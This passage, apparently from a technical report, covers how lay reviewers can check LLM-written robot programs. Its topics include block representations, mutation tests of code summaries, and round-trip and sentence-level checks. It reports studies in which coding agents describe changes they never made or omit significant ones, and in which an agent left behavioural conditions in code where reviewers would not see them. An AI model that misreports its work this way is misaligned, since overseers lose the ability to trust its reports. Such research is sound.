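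The guarantee also covers little of what is inside a block. A "Pick" block shows the object's name but not the gripping force or approach height, which are stored in the database. A "shake" block looks the same whether the recorded motion is gentle or violent. If a colleague re-records the motion, the robot will behave differently even though the blocks have not changed. The RAPID speed name `vR7_rapid` has the same problem, because its value is in another file.

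The simulator can reveal a violent shake, but it can't sense a real touch. The user has to declare in advance whether the condition is true or false, so each run shows only one outcome. Gargioni had not yet tested the system with non-programmers. Pharmacists gave mostly positive feedback on a related version that used neither Blockly nor the simulator.

A system built on this plan might show the tray program as follows:

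```
REPEAT while [parts on tray]
    PICK  [tray part]
    PLACE [bin]
```

These three blocks are accurate, and they are about as informative as the sentence "The robot puts the parts in the bin". The designer can do much better by giving each block a slot for every value the reviewer needs, and refusing to run a program with an empty slot:

```
REPEAT while [parts on tray]    at most [no limit] times
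    PICK  [tray part]    speed [0.8] m/s    force [60] N
                         if the grip fails [carry on]
    PLACE [bin]          speed [1.2] m/s
```

The model can't leave out the maximum number of repeats, because that slot is required. If it enters "no limit", an operator can see that and object. The operator can also change 1.2 to 0.9 and know that the robot will receive 0.9. However, someone would have to rebuild the tray program from blocks before it could go into such a system, and the template would need instructions for each possible response to a failed grip.

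### What the fixed part can guarantee

Several other robot systems have the model write in a restricted language, and they differ in what the fixed software checks. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) defines a language with a dozen skills, such as `FORWARD`, `GOTO` and `GRASP`. A compiler checks each program and converts it to Python by fixed rules. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the error message and tries again.

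"Correctness" in the title means that the program follows the rules of the language. For example, `FORWARD` must be followed by a positive number, so that the robot can't go backwards by mistake. A program that picks up the wrong bottle would still count as correct. The language had no loops or conditions, which Chen and colleagues left for later, so it could not express the tray program. Leaving them out makes programs much easier to summarise but rules out most useful jobs.

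Other designs keep conditions and restrict the actions. *CommandSwarm* (2026) has a model write behaviour trees, which are diagrams of conditions and actions, for groups of robots. The software treats any tree with an unlisted action or condition as a failure. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (2026), the model retrieves a list of the robot's skills before writing a tree, and the robot's software validates the tree before running it. Nearly all trees passed validation in a study of 110 simulated tasks and 14 tasks on a real wheeled robot. Such checks ensure that the robot can do what every block describes, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it should.

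*BehaVerify* (2026) takes the idea of a single source further. Its software reads a behaviour tree from one file and builds one internal model, which it uses to generate the robot's code, draw the tree and run a formal check. The check either proves that a stated property holds or returns a counterexample, which the software can display. The diagram a reviewer sees would therefore show the same program that was checked and turned into code. Someone with the right training would still have to write the properties, such as "the arm never makes more than three attempts".

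### When behaviour moves out of view

A readable layer shows reviewers only the logic that the model puts in it. In the Pepper humanoid experiments by Berenz and colleagues, the robot executes the same script that people read, but when the coding agent had no design rules, about half of the logic ended up in Python instead.

The agent had to write both the script and the Python functions it refers to. Without the rules, the agent followed the ordinary programming habits it had learned in training. It put 24 behavioural conditions into the Python functions, compared with 11 when it had the rules. It also never used the script's `targeting` keyword, which ties an action to a detected object, whereas it used the keyword ten times with the rules.

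The rule about showing safety constraints in the script would suit any summary, but it was only an instruction to a language model, not something software enforced. The agent still left 11 conditions in Python, where the reviewer wouldn't see them. A stronger arrangement would let the model combine only actions that engineers have written, tested and documented. If the model can also write the action called `patrol`, the reviewer knows only its name, as with the emergency function that opened the windows during a fire.

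These scripts also show that numbered steps don't suit every program. The robot evaluates all the statements continuously and their order makes no difference, so numbering them would suggest a sequence that doesn't exist. When two actions need the same part of the robot, such as the head, the robot runs the one with the higher priority. For a robot that greets visitors, stays near its post and recharges when its battery is low, a reviewer needs a list of situations, the response to each, and which response takes priority when two situations occur together.

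### Blocks with help from a model

In *Robo-Blocks*, GPT-4o helps the user write a story about a small social robot called Misty, then turns the story into goals with hints about which blocks to use. The user puts the program together by hand.

Fourteen beginners tried it, and eleven used the hints. Four of them could not complete a task because a hint referred to something Misty couldn't do, such as setting off an alarm every hour, even though the model's instructions listed the robot's abilities. Participants searched the menus for blocks that didn't exist.

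This frustrated them, but it is a good way to fail from a safety point of view. A free-form explanation could mention an hourly alarm that the program doesn't contain, and a reviewer might approve the program because of it. Here the invented function never got into a program because there was no block for it.

Blocks did not give people a realistic idea of what the robot could perceive. One participant had expected a modern robot to understand its surroundings, and suggested, "The most important thing would be to say it doesn't know its environment." An operator looking at the three-block tray program could likewise expect the arm to notice a dropped part. The participants in *Robo-Blocks* built their own programs, so the study doesn't show how well blocks work for someone reviewing a program that a model assembled.

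### How well people read blocks and graphs

*Block-based or graph-based?* (Ritschel, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on reading. The researchers recruited 113 people online who reported no experience of programming or robotics, and had them work with a simulated mobile robot that carries items between machines. One group saw the robot's triggers, the conditions for starting a task (such as "the machine has finished and the gripper is empty"), as blocks. The other group saw them as data-flow graphs, in which lines show how separate signals combine into a single yes or no.

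After training and two programming tasks, 110 participants read two complicated triggers and chose the correct plain-language description of each from four options. With blocks, 85% and 78% answered correctly, compared with 65% and 62% with graphs. Both differences were statistically significant.

Participants then saw the same triggers in the other format, and both groups on average preferred the graphs. Ritschel and colleagues suggest that the graphs may have looked more interesting, or that their careful manual layout helped. How much people like a format is a poor guide to how well they understand it, so the 12 participants who found Cocobo's flowchart intuitive did not necessarily understand it well.

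The result doesn't show that blocks are better than flowcharts, because these graphs showed how conditions combine, while a flowchart shows the order of actions. The blocks also had a special layout that spread each condition over several lines. Around a fifth of the answers about blocks were still wrong, although the participants had just spent about half an hour on tutorials and more time writing triggers themselves. A reviewer who sees such a condition for the first time may well do worse, so a system should use fixed rules to generate a plain sentence and show it next to any block with nested conditions.

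Misreadings matter more when reviewers can run a program straight after reading it. In *RoboBlockly Studio* (2026), a teaching tool, the blocks appear in the chat with a "Run the Robot" button, and nobody can interrupt or control the robot during the run. That may be acceptable for a small classroom robot, but it would be a bad design for the tray program, whose endless loop ends only when someone presses stop.

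### Choosing a method

No experiment here tested all three methods on the same programs, so this comparison relies on how the systems work:

| | Free explanation | Rule-based translation | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code coverage** | Accepts any code, but may skip parts of it | Every line the rules recognise; fails visibly on the rest | Everything in the representation, and nothing outside it |
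| **Readability** | Good; can condense a long program | Literal and long | Good if the blocks use the site's own terms |
| **Hidden detail** | Whatever the model leaves out, which can vary between runs | What happens inside each command, unless a template covers it | Stored forces, positions and motions, unless the block has slots for them |
| **Main source of divergence** | The model misreads or glosses over the code | A template is wrong or misleading | The model misreads the request, or a block's contents differ from what its name suggests |
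| **Engineering effort** | Low: instructions for the model and a display | Moderate: a parser and a template for each command | High: a language, converters, a program template and a library of items |
| **The tray's 1.2 m/s** | May appear | Always appears | Appears if the block has a speed slot |

A shared representation with required slots is worth the effort for a site that does a narrow range of jobs, such as moving known parts between known places. Such a site needs few blocks, engineers can test each one, and the operator can correct a number without using the model again.

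For a site with existing programs in Python or RAPID, rebuilding everything from blocks is usually unrealistic, and it makes more sense to combine the other two methods. Rules can extract every speed, force, height and waiting time, along with every loop that has no limit, and a model can write a short description of the whole job. The display should keep the two separate and label them, so that the reviewer knows which facts come directly from the code. If the model merged them into one text, the numbers would pass through the model again, and the reviewer would again be relying on a free-form explanation.

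## Details that summaries lose or misstate

A model that explains a program in its own words may include the tray's 1.2 m/s speed or leave it out. Researchers have measured how often summaries keep details like this, though mostly in ordinary Python. The most useful measurements are in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which tested changed numbers, altered conditions and missing steps. These are close to the parameters, loops and edge cases that matter in a robot program.

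### Changing one thing and summarising again

Software testers sometimes put small faults into a program on purpose, to see whether its tests fail. These deliberate changes are called mutations, and Khatib and colleagues used them to test summaries:

1. They gave a model a program with the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English."
2. They changed one thing in the program, so that it behaved differently.
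3. In a fresh session, they gave the model the changed program with the same prompt.
4. A person compared the two explanations. If the texts revealed what had changed, the model passed.

A value mutation changes a number or setting. A decision mutation changes a comparison or an arithmetic operator, such as by turning `>` into `<`. A statement mutation removes, repeats or moves a line. In one of the easier cases, a sorting function checked whether a list had more than one item, and the researchers changed the 1 to a 2. GPT-4's second explanation gave the new number, so it passed.

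The person judging had both texts side by side, but a lay reviewer normally has only one. A model could also fail if its summary was true but too general to reveal the change. The scores therefore measure whether the summary included a detail, which is slightly different from whether it was accurate.

### How many changes reached the summary

The first experiment used 12 Python programs with 27 mutations each, 324 in all. GPT-4 passed on 38.9% of them, but the rate varied widely by type of program: 76.5% for single functions, 33.3% for programs built as one class (a bundle of data and functions), 28.4% for programs with several classes, and 17.3% for multi-threaded programs, which do several things at once. The median length was 60 lines for passes and 116 for failures. Complex programs also tend to be long, so it is hard to tell whether complexity or length caused the failures. GPT-4 had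 largely written these programs itself, which should have made them easier for it to explain.

The position of the change within the program made no measurable difference. The kind of change had no significant effect overall, although in programs with several classes GPT-4 passed on 48% of value mutations but only 15% of statement mutations.

The tray program is most like the single functions. Code for a robot cell in which one part moves the arm while another monitors the conveyor is more like the multi-threaded programs.

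For the second experiment, the researchers took 50 short programs from a collection of puzzles. People had written the solutions from scratch or from sources that were not public, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each program received one mutation of each kind, and two models explained the results:

| Kind of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 58% | 92% |
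| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| All 150 | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 did much better but still missed about one change in seven. Of its 22 misses, 12 were statement mutations, a category that would include a deleted `open_gripper()`. The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs, where they expect its score to fall, though not as far as GPT-4's.

It is unclear whether robot code would be easier or harder to summarize accurately than puzzle solutions. Puzzle solutions follow well-known methods, so a mutated line often looks wrong, and GPT-5.2 called the changed code a bug or used similar words in more than 48% of its passes. A gripping force of 90 N instead of 60 N would not look wrong. However, robot programs often put the number right beside a word such as `speed` or `force`, and copying it into a summary is easier than working out how a changed comparison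 affects a search.

### Too little detail

Khatib and colleagues found that the summaries failed in two ways, the first being that the text was sometimes too general. One program finds the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, and uses a helper function to look up which group a point belongs to. The researchers deleted the result from one of the function's `return` lines, which would cause an error elsewhere in the program. Both of GPT-4's explanations described the lookup in general terms, and neither mentioned the returned result.

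A summary can be accurate but incomplete. For example, "The robot puts the parts in the bin" is true whether the robot moves at 0.3 m/s or 3 m/s.

A summary can mention the right topic but lose a detail through vague wording. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, had GPT-5.4-mini write statements of what two software projects do. They found wording flaws in 24.5% of the statements that were supposed to be high quality. These flaws include unmeasurable terms, such as "sufficient" and "as needed", and milder faults, such as the passive voice. The human judges often disagreed, so the percentage is rough. In a robot summary, "closes the gripper with sufficient force" would give the reviewer no value to compare with a force limit.

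### The usual program instead of the actual one

The other failure produces false statements. GPT-4 recognised a familiar kind of program and described how such programs normally work, even where this one differed. Khatib and colleagues give several examples:

- **The smallest item.** A function called `get_min` returned the first item of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest item at the front. The researchers made it return the last item. GPT-4 still wrote, "This method returns the smallest element in the heap".
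- **The next item.** In a standard sorting method called merge sort, they deleted `j += 1`, a line that moves the program on to the next item. GPT-4's explanation still included that step.
- **The load factor.** A storage program divided the number of items by its capacity to decide when to expand. They changed the division to multiplication, and GPT-4 still described a division.
- **The wallet label.** A program printed each customer's name and wallet balance. The changed version printed the contents of the shopping cart but kept the label "Wallet:" in front. According to GPT-4, it "prints out the list of customers and their wallet balances".

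A model could easily make the same mistake when summarizing the tray program. Programs that empty a tray normally move on to a new part each time, so the model might write "then it takes the next part", but `next_part()` returns the same part after a failed grip.

A problem similar to the wallet label can arise with robots that talk. Suppose a program contains `say("Checking the grip")` and then moves the arm without checking anything. A summary might include a grip check that the robot only announced.

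Other experiments confirm that names and messages strongly influence summaries. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs with meaningless ones but left the behaviour unchanged. On larger programs, the score for GPT-4o's summaries, which GPT-4o also judged, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3's score fell by only 11 points. When GPT-4o summarised a Minesweeper game without its original names, it no longer identified the game and instead described the code line by line.

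False names do more harm than missing ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave programs names from unrelated code, and the models' answers often shifted towards what those names suggested. Different prompts and extra training did not fix this. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) inserted false messages into programs as print statements, which display text without affecting the result. Across 17 models, accuracy at predicting a program's output fell by about 13 percentage points on average. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect but did not remove it.

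These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. There is still a risk for reviewers, because the model that writes a robot program also chooses many of its names. If it calls a function `safe_approach`, a second model may describe the approach as safe. Removing every name would work poorly, since the summarizing model needs the names of documented commands to explain the program. An untested compromise is to keep those names and replace the ones the code-writing model invented with neutral names.

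### Inventing and omitting

Which failure is more common depends on the model. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied the descriptions that coding agents attach to changes they submit for human review. This setting is closer to approving a robot program than a laboratory puzzle is, although the reviewers could read code.

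An automatic score marked 1.7% of 23,247 descriptions that AI coding agents wrote of their code changes as badly inconsistent with those changes. The score is based on length, file types and kind of task, so it could not detect a wrong number, such as 0.8 in place of 1.2. In a hand-checked sample, it found only 55% of the clear mismatches. Researchers also sorted 432 flawed descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was a claim about changes the agent had not made, while 22.0% left out significant changes. False claims were the main problem in 74% of the flawed descriptions from GitHub Copilot, whereas omissions were the most common problem for Cursor.

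*RubberDuckBench* (2026) asked models 15 questions about code and deducted points separately for invented and omitted information. On average, models gave answers containing invented information to 58.3% of the questions. Several of the models that invented least still scored poorly overall, mostly because they left things out. A site that chose its summarising model only for making few false statements could therefore end up with summaries that give the reviewer very little information.

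### Better prompts and direct comparison

Khatib and colleagues used one plain prompt of the kind an untrained person might type. In *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) reviewed research on other ways of prompting and report that a bare instruction often produces summaries without enough detail, and that adding a few example summaries can help. However, most of the studies they reviewed scored a summary by how many words it shared with a reference text, so a summary whose only error was the wrong speed could score almost full marks.

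Giving the model both versions of an edited program helps. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) made one to five changes to short Python programs, only one of which affected the program's behaviour. The models received both versions and had to pick the kind of change responsible from a list of nine. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 43.51% to 93.51% when it was asked to reason step by step. Adding a worked example did not help. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest of the five models, at 97.07%.

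A model can detect that something has changed without being able to identify the change. Mistral-Small-24B correctly judged, in 94.71% of cases, whether two programs behaved the same, but it identified the responsible change in only 54.44%. Listing every change in a workable order was harder still: the best model did this for 39.27% of pairs, and no model exceeded 1.11% when there were five changes. These results are a further reason to have ordinary software list the changed lines.

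The closest test on robot software is in *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta, 2026). ROS2 is a widely used framework in which a robot's software consists of many components that exchange messages. The researchers gave nine models a structured list of the components and connections in each of three systems, then asked 1,230 questions, such as whether two components communicate. The models answered 98.22% correctly on average. Of the 300 wrong answers, 249 concerned the largest system, so size was a problem here too.

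That result is encouraging, but the questions were about connections, and the models did not have to select what to mention. A model can answer "What is the speed on the way to the bin?" correctly and still leave the speed out when asked for a summary. This suggests asking the model the questions from the contents checklist one at a time instead of asking it to explain the program.

### Many values in one program

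Even a high success rate for each detail can leave a summary with gaps. The tray program contains four numbers. Suppose that a summary conveys each one with a probability of 0.92, GPT-5.2's score for changed values, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all four reach the operator is

0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72, or about 72%.

For a program with twenty values, it is

0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19, or about 19%.

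To have a 95% chance of conveying all twenty, the model would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time on each.

These figures only illustrate how errors add up. The errors are probably not independent, since a summary that leaves out one number may well leave out the others. If the misses always occurred together, summaries would convey all four values 92% of the time, and if they never did, 68% of the time. The 92% comes from only 50 changes to puzzle programs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%, which would put the independent four-value result between 43% and 88%. The rate might be higher than any of these figures for a robot program with clearly labelled numbers, and lower for a long one with its speeds in another file.

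### Running the test on robot code

A site or a supplier can run the mutation test on its own programs. Here are three changes to the tray program, each made separately:

| Change | What the robot does now | Summary that passes | Summary that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| `speed=1.2` becomes `speed=0.9` | Carries parts to the bin within the site's limit | "It goes to the bin at 0.9 m/s" | "It moves at 0.8 m/s" |
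| `while parts_on_tray():` becomes `while True:` | Keeps going after the tray is empty | "It repeats until someone presses stop" | "It repeats until the tray is empty" |
| Someone deletes `open_gripper()` | Never releases the part | "It takes the part to the bin but does not let go" | "It puts each part in the bin" |

The failing summaries all describe what a typical program does. The two-sentence summary that the operator first received would fail all three tests if the model repeated it after each change.

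The result is more trustworthy if the tester runs each changed program in simulation to confirm that it behaves differently. For example, altering `set_speed(0.8)` has no effect in a program where every move sets its own speed, so an unchanged summary would be correct. Similarly, Saghatchian and colleagues kept a behaviour-changing edit only if it made at least one of the program's tests fail.

A model can also word the same explanation differently each time it runs. Khatib and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the model's randomness to zero, but many chat products don't offer that option. The tester can instead have the model summarise the unchanged program several times to see how much the text varies between runs.

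The person comparing the texts shouldn't know what the change was, and some pairs should come from identical programs to discourage guessing. Khatib and colleagues judged the texts themselves. Two of them agreed on 96.6% of cases in the first experiment, and one person judged the second. At a robot site, someone who will approve programs is a better judge than a programmer.

Edge cases need a stricter version of the test. Suppose an engineer adds a grip check to the tray program:

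```
close_gripper(force=60)
if not holding_part():
    stop_and_alert()
```

The new summary reads, "If the grip fails, the robot stops and alerts the operator." The engineer then deletes the grip check, and that sentence disappears from the next summary. Someone comparing the two summaries would notice, so the model would pass by the rule Khatib and colleagues used. But a reviewer who received only the second summary would find nothing about grips and might never think to ask. When a check is missing, the model should pass only if the second summary states that the program does not perform it.

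Three changes can reveal that a summariser is bad, but passing them is far from enough to approve it. Even a model that passed 60 varied changes in a row could have a true failure rate as high as 5%. It makes sense to focus most of the changes on details where an error could hurt someone, such as speeds, forces and stopping conditions, and to repeat the test whenever the site changes its model, prompt or command library.

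## Checking a summary against its code

Software can check a summary before the reviewer receives it. The simplest check needs only a parser, while the most demanding needs a simulation of the robot. Free-form explanations need checking most, because a summary built by rules or from a shared representation already takes its numbers from the program. Researchers have tested the text checks mainly on ordinary Java and Python code, and the motion checks on a robot arm.

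### Matching numbers, loops and branches

A parser breaks code into its grammatical parts. A short script can use the result to list every number, loop and branch in the program, then look for a sentence about each one. (A branch is a point where the program chooses what to do, such as an `if` line.) For the tray program and the short summary that the operator received, the result would be:

| In the code | In the summary |
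|---|---|
| Default speed, 0.8 | "It moves at 0.8 m/s" |
| Loop while parts remain on the tray | "until the tray is empty" |
| Height above the part, 0.10 | Nothing |
| Gripping force, 60 | Nothing |
| Speed to the bin, 1.2 | Nothing |

This check takes almost no effort to run, and it would have caught the missing 1.2 m/s. The script should also report that the program has no branches. An engineer would know from this that nothing in these lines responds to a failed grip.

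The script needs unit conversions, so that "10 cm" matches 0.10, and a list of everyday words for each command. Even with these, it can't check whether a sentence is true. It would pass "The robot lowers the gripper at 1.2 m/s and carries parts to the bin at 0.8 m/s", which swaps the two speeds. It would also accept "until the tray is empty" as a description of the loop, although the phrase doesn't mention that the loop has no limit on attempts.

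Checking that the summary covers each part of the code finds omissions, while checking each claim in the summary against the code finds inventions. Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, built a checker that does the second. It looks in the code for each program element that the summary mentions, then asks a language model whether the sentences about that element are correct. In one example, the summary said that a Java method called `getJobID()` connected to a database, but the method only returned −1 and the code contained no database.

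The researchers tested the checker on 411 summaries, of which 130 contained at least one such error. With GPT-4o, the checker scored 0.73 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.28 when simply asked to find the errors. But the checker could miss a name reworded in the summary, such as "prepared statement" for `PreparedStatement`. Plain-language summaries reword nearly everything, so a robot version would depend heavily on its list of everyday words.

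*DocPrism* (2025) presents a checker that looks for contradictions between code and its documentation but ignores omissions, on the grounds that documentation is naturally shorter than code. This makes sense for programmers, who can read the code when they need more detail. Lay reviewers can't, so their summaries need to be checked for omissions as well as contradictions.

The same technique can compare a request with a program. Before running a simulation, the system in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* checks that the RAPID code contains the objects, tools, signals and movements the user asked for.

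### Checking each sentence with a model

To find the swapped speeds, a checker has to understand the sentence. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, developed a method that has a language model judge a summary one sentence at a time. They first had three models summarise 100 Python and Java functions, and three people marked the errors in the 300 summaries. Nearly all the errors were of four types, shown here with invented examples for the tray program:

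| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 14% | "It puts each part on the conveyor" |
| Wrong type of value | 15% | "The program gets a photograph of the next part" |
| Wrong behaviour | 35% | "After a failed grip, it tries a different part" |
| Irrelevant or unsupported content | 33% | "This keeps nearby workers safe" |

ReFEree gives the model the code and information about the functions the code uses. For each sentence of the summary, the model answers four yes-or-no questions, one for each type of error. The score is the share of questions on which the model found no error. The information about functions matters for robot programs, because nobody can judge the third example without knowing what `next_part()` does after a failed grip.

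The answers about individual sentences were correct about 93% of the time. The overall scores agreed less well with people's ratings of whole summaries, with an average correlation of 0.459 for Python and 0.480 for Java, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both correlations were higher than those of the 13 other methods tested. Without the information about other functions, the correlations fell to 0.404 for Python and 0.438 for Java.

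The average score is a poor basis for approving a robot summary because a single serious error barely lowers it. The fuller tray summary has 12 sentences, so the model would give 48 answers. If the only error were a wrong speed, the score would be 47/48, or 98%. Acting on each failed sentence is safer, although it produces false alarms. At 93% accuracy, the model would get about three of the 48 answers wrong.

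The test was somewhat artificial. Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT put at least one error of the four types into each summary, so the checker was tested on the kinds of error it was designed to find. ReFEree also does not measure completeness, so a summary with no speeds could pass.

According to *CASCADE* (2026), checks that rely entirely on a language model are volatile and prone to false alarms, which can make developers reluctant to use them. Its checker generates tests instead, and is designed to raise few false alarms even if it misses more real mismatches. The opposite balance might suit a robot site better for speeds and forces, because an engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while a missed error could injure someone.

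### Writing the program again from the summary

A round-trip check tests accuracy and completeness together. A model that has not seen the original code writes a program from the summary, and the checker compares the two programs. If the summary left out the gripping force, the new program will probably use a different one.

In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) define a description as equivalent to a piece of code, for a particular model and surrounding context, if the model can generate the code from the description and that context. The new code can look different as long as it behaves the same. This definition replaces the vague question of whether a text matches some code with a comparison of two programs, which a computer can often make by running them.

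Their tool, Documentary, uses the check to improve descriptions of Python functions:

1. The model writes the function from its current description, its first line and the rest of the file.
2. The same model compares the new function with the original and lists any differences.
3. If it judges them equivalent, the tool returns the description.
4. Otherwise, the model corrects the statements that caused the differences and adds whatever was missing, and the process starts again.

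The tool allows five rounds by default. If none succeeds, the model removes any statement that doesn't match anything in the original code, and the tool tries the description one last time.

Eghbali and colleagues tried this on 238 functions with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. They judged success by running each function's existing tests on the new code. Documentary produced an equivalent description for 127 functions (53.4%), compared with 81 (34.0%) when the model wrote a description in one step. On average, an attempt took 34 seconds and cost about one cent. Half the functions had nine lines or fewer, and the success rate was lower for longer functions.

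Of the descriptions the tool labeled equivalent, only 66.4% were equivalent according to the tests. A stronger model would probably do better, but it makes sense to run both programs whenever possible instead of relying on a model's assessment.

Another weakness of the comparison for robot programs is that the judge's instructions include the sentence "Ignore all implicit errors and exceptions." Eghbali and colleagues added it because a model without information about which inputs a function will receive might flag differences that never arise in practice. In a robot program, however, such errors can be the edge cases the reviewer most needs to know about. Suppose something blocks the camera and `next_part()` returns nothing. One version of the program might crash and leave the arm over the tray, while another might send the arm to the bin with an empty gripper. The judge could call these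 versions equivalent. For robots, the comparison should instead give the judge a list of likely failures and ask what each program does in each case.

### How much detail a round trip needs

Descriptions that pass a round trip tend to be long. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model described 11 code files and then rewrote each one from its description alone. Results were better when the description was longer relative to the code, with a correlation of 0.88. The new code passed none of the original tests for four files, all of which had descriptions less than 45% as long as the code. For a file of 1,869 lines with a description 39% as long, the new versions passed 18% of the tests on average.

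A lay summary has to be fairly short, so it would be better for software to check it against the code only on the facts the reviewer needs, such as speeds, forces and stopping conditions.

### A round trip for the tray summary

Suppose a model receives the robot's list of commands and the operator's short summary: "The robot picks up each part and puts it in the bin until the tray is empty. It moves at 0.8 m/s." It might write this invented program:

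```
set_speed(0.8)
while parts_on_tray():
    p = next_part()
    move_to(above(p, 0.15))
    move_to(p)
    close_gripper(force=40)
    move_to(above(p, 0.15))
    move_to(BIN)
    open_gripper()
```

Three of the original eight lines have not come back correctly:

- `move_to(above(p, 0.10))` now has a height of 15 cm.
- `close_gripper(force=60)` now has a force of 40 N.
- `move_to(BIN, speed=1.2)` has lost its speed, so the robot would carry parts at 0.8 m/s.

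The last difference shows that the statement about speed is false. The new program also has an extra line that lifts each part before moving to the bin. This line comes from an assumption an operator might also make, that the arm rises clear of the tray first, but the original program doesn't do this.

The comparison misses the other two defects because the new program also has no limit on attempts and no grip check. After reading the summary, the operator expected the tray to empty, and the model wrote the same endless loop from it. A round trip tests whether a model can recreate the code from its summary, but the reviewer needs to know what the code will make the robot do.

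One remedy is to ask the second model for predictions instead of a program, such as what happens if the same part slips out of the gripper every time. The model might answer from the short summary that the robot keeps going until the tray is empty, but an engineer who simulates the program would find that it never finishes. Eghbali and colleagues tested something similar with Python functions. A model that saw a description but not the code correctly predicted 74.2% of results with Documentary's descriptions, 70.2% with descriptions written in one step, and 58.3% with the original human-written ones.

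### When a model guesses correctly

An incomplete summary can pass a round trip if the model fills the gaps with lucky or well-informed guesses. Suppose every other program at the site grips with 60 N from a height of 10 cm. A model that has seen those programs will probably use the same values, so both will reappear in the regenerated code even though the summary omits them. Documentary shows the model the rest of the file, which can provide clues that a lay reviewer never sees.

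In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) measured how much a model's description contributes to the round trip. They ran it once with the description and once with the placeholder "TODO: Implement," then compared the success rates. On a set of short Python problems, Gemini Nano 2 succeeded 18.9% of the time with its own descriptions, only 3.7 percentage points more than the roughly 15.2% it managed without them. Even with the placeholder, the function names often gave away what the code should do.

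A site can run the same comparison with an empty summary. It can also change ordinary values to unusual ones before generating the summary, much as the mutation tests do. If the force becomes 47 N, a model that guesses will probably still write 60 N. The model that does the rewriting should be given only the summary and the command documentation.

Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could also pass the round-trip test by copying the code into its description. A lay reviewer would find that description no easier to understand than the code itself.

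False remarks can also go undetected if the code doesn't depend on them. One of Documentary's supposedly equivalent descriptions covers a function that sets which websites may use a service. It correctly states that the list of permitted sites is empty by default, but adds that this means "allowing all origins", or every website. An empty list doesn't do that in the web framework the function uses. A tray summary that called 60 N "a gentle grip" would also reproduce the right number but falsely reassure the operator. A sentence-by-sentence check is better suited to finding such mistakes.

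### Translating formal rules back into English

Some robot systems state requirements in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and when. Few people can read it, so reviewers of these requirements face the same problem as reviewers of code. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) checks such requirements by translating them back into English.

One model turns a person's instruction into a formula. A second model, which sees only the formula, describes it in English and must include every time interval. A third compares this description with the original instruction and gives four scores out of 100, one each for logical structure, words such as "always" and "eventually", time limits, and overall meaning.

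The separate score for time limits can expose an error that sounds harmless. Here is one of their rejected examples, with a robot and a safety gate in place of the original symbols:

- **Instruction:** "If the gate opens, the arm must stay still from 3 to 12 seconds afterwards."
- **Back-translation:** "Between 3 and 12 seconds from now, the arm must be still whenever the gate is open."

Under the faulty rule, the arm could keep moving if someone opened the gate a minute later. The judge gave 95 for logical structure but only 40 for time limits. The average of all four scores was 68, low enough for the system to reject the formula. In a longer rule, one wrong time might lower the average less, so a robot site should use the lowest score to decide whether to reject a formula.

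The method worked much better for rules about where objects should be than for rules about signals and time intervals. Given one wrong formula and one correct one, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 87% of the time for the location rules and 63% of the time for the signal rules, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues raised these figures to 92% and 71% by also having the model translate each instruction five times and measuring how often the results agreed. Agreement alone was weak evidence that a formula was correct, because 37.5% of the formulas that the model produced consistently for the signal rules were still wrong.

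The system withholds formulas that look too suspicious. It sets the threshold using examples with known answers and a limit on risk. With 600 examples and a limit of 10%, at most 59 wrong formulas may get through, because (59 + 1) ÷ (600 + 1) is just under 0.1. The 10% is a share of all requests, including those the system withholds. For the rules about signals, the system accepted about 35% of formulas, or roughly 210 out of 600. If 59 of those were wrong, the error rate among accepted formulas would be 28%. Someone who relies on such a system needs to know this error rate. The guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the examples.

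### Checking a plan against readable rules

Once a rule is in formal notation, software can test a plan against it. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) does this for people without technical training. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request, such as "only one person can be escorted at a time", and translates them into temporal logic. It then translates them back into English, and the user ticks the ones that are correct. A model checker, which examines every state a system can reach, tests the plan and lists any broken rules. GPT-4 uses the list to revise the plan, for up to three attempts in all.

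For a robot, this would let the reviewer approve a few short rules instead of working out the program's consequences from a summary. The tray operator could approve "The arm never moves faster than 1.0 m/s" and "The robot tries each part at most three times", and the original program would break both. But the study involved everyday planning, such as cooking and scheduling, not robot code.

Twelve people used VeriPlan with and without its main features. They rated the full system higher than a language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Without the feature for checking and correcting rules, five of them gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules. These results concern people's impressions, not how many plans were correct.

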